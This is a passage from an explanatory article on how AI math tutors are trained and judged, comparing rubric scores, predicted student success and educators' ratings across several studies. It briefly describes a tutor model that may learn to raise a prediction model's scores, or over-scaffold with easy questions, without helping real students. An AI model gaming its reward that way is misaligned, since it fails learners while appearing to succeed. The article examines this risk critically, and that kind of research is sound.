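| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama after preference training | 0.65 | 9.37 |

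The two versions of Llama trained only on example replies had the same predicted success, though one scored nearly twice as high on the rubric. GPT-4o and the final model scored almost the same on the rubric, but the final model's predicted success was a third higher. When the researchers gave more weight to predicted success, it generally rose and the rubric score generally fell, so the two aims conflicted somewhat.

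However, no real student answered any of these questions. GPT-3.5 simulates the students in *MathDial*, and the model that predicts their answers also produced the final test scores, so the tutor may have learned to write replies that raise that model's scores without helping real students. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the prediction model assigns the higher probability to the correct one about 76% of the time, which makes it useful but error-prone.

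Scarlatos and colleagues also asked two university students to predict which of three replies was most likely to get a correct answer from the learner. On average, both favoured the trained model's replies, but their rankings barely agreed (Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The replies were often close, and the two volunteers weren't teachers. Still, if people can't agree on how a learner will respond in the next message, it is hard to be confident in their predictions of what the learner will be able to do a week later.

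Even in data from real students, a correct next answer isn't the same as learning. A tutor can make a correct answer more likely by asking an easier question. If the student who got x = 10 is asked "What is 8 divided by 2?", they will almost certainly say 4, and may still not know why they should have subtracted the 6. A model trained on next answers alone could learn to over-scaffold. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a label based on success during practice would have favoured GPT Base over the textbook, although students with GPT Base did worse on the exam.

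A better label would be whether the learner correctly answers a later question without help, such as the first question of the next unit on Eedi. But each session produces only one such label, after many replies, so it doesn't show which replies helped.

### What ratings are good for

The best argument for using educators' ratings is that learning is hard to measure. A panel can judge a pair of replies in minutes, before any student has seen them, and can explain what is wrong with the worse one. Google learned from the reasons for the edits on Eedi that LearnLM pressed some students for too long, which the 66.2% success rate could not have shown. Educators also draw on research into how people learn, so their preferences reflect more than personal taste.

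A model can learn the outward signs of good teaching without the judgment behind them. For example, the scoring model from *MathTutorBench* gave a high score to a question about a step the student had already got right. In the GRE study, scores for the six recommended behaviours did not help identify the AI tutors whose students gained most, but the gains were too noisy for this to be strong evidence against the behaviours. Educators who read a whole conversation could judge tutors better than a fixed list of behaviours, but they may also overrate a tutor that sounds like a teacher.

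Ratings are probably most reliable as a guide to learning when an educator rejects a reply for a specific fault, such as solving the whole problem for a student who hasn't tried it. The Turkish experiment gives some reason to expect that fault to reduce learning. Ratings are a much less certain guide when two competent replies differ in style, or when one tutor asks slightly more questions than another. The best current models differ in these ways.

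If educators' ratings didn't match test scores, the ratings wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Students in the GRE study, the Eedi trial and the Turkish experiment took the test on the same day as the tutoring. An educator who withholds an answer may be thinking about what the student will be able to do in a month, which none of these experiments measured.
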